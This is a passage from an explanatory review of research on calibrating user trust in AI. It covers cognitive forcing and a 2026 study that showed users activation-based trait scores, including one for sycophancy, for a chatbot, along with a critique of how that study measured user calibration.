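The benefits were also uneven. People with a high need for cognition, a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking, gained more than others. Buçinca and colleagues call for research on how much forcing to use and when. One option is to require a first answer only when the model's confidence is low. This would spare people most of the effort but miss every mistake the model makes with high confidence.

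Experiments that record a first answer, including those of Zhang and colleagues and Yao, already contain this kind of forcing, whichever display they test.

### Showing a chatbot's internal state

Another approach shows people what is happening inside the model during a conversation, instead of explaining single answers. In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026) built such a display for Llama 3.1 8B. It showed the model's scores on six traits, including empathy, toxicity and sycophancy (the tendency to tell users what they want to hear).

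The scores come from activations, the numbers that the model computes internally as it processes text. For each trait, the researchers prompted the model to show the trait in some replies and its opposite in others. The difference between the average activations for the two sets gave them a direction for that trait, *v*. During a conversation, they took the activations *a* at the end of each user message, just before the model replied, and calculated

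score = (*a* · *v*) / ‖*v*‖²

which measures how far the activations lie in the trait's direction. They then rescaled the scores so that people could compare traits.

In the experiment, 246 people each had two ten-minute conversations and rated the chatbot on the six traits before and after each one. Nobody saw the scores during the first conversation. During the second, some people still saw no scores, some saw scores based only on the chatbot's initial instructions, and some saw a display that updated after every message.

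People who saw either display gave ratings closer to the chatbot's average scores over the conversation than people who saw neither, by a modest 0.36 standard deviations. The updating display did better than the fixed one, by 0.32 standard deviations (p = 0.037). During the study, people without a display became significantly more confident that they could predict the chatbot's behaviour, while those with one did not. Karny and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the displays tempered overconfidence, but it doesn't establish that the groups differed.

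The main problem is that the researchers judged participants' ratings against the same scores that the displays showed. Someone who copied the display would appear well calibrated even if the scores misdescribed the chatbot. The researchers reply that participants had to combine scores from the whole conversation rather than read off a number. That makes copying harder, but the updating display kept a history of the scores that participants could consult.

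One participant asked the chatbot for advice on making friends, ignored the display and gave the chatbot the highest possible rating for empathy. The chatbot's replies read as supportive, but its empathy score was negative throughout, so the study counted the rating as a very large error. The participant may have missed something real about the model's internal state, or the score may have measured empathy poorly in that conversation.

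In the researchers' test, the scores closely tracked the trait strength specified in the model's instructions, with an *R*² of at least 0.90 for all six traits, where 1 would be a perfect linear fit. But instructions to be empathetic at level 7 out of 10 are easier to classify than an ordinary conversation about loneliness. Independent ratings of the chatbot's replies would have provided a standard that didn't come from the display.
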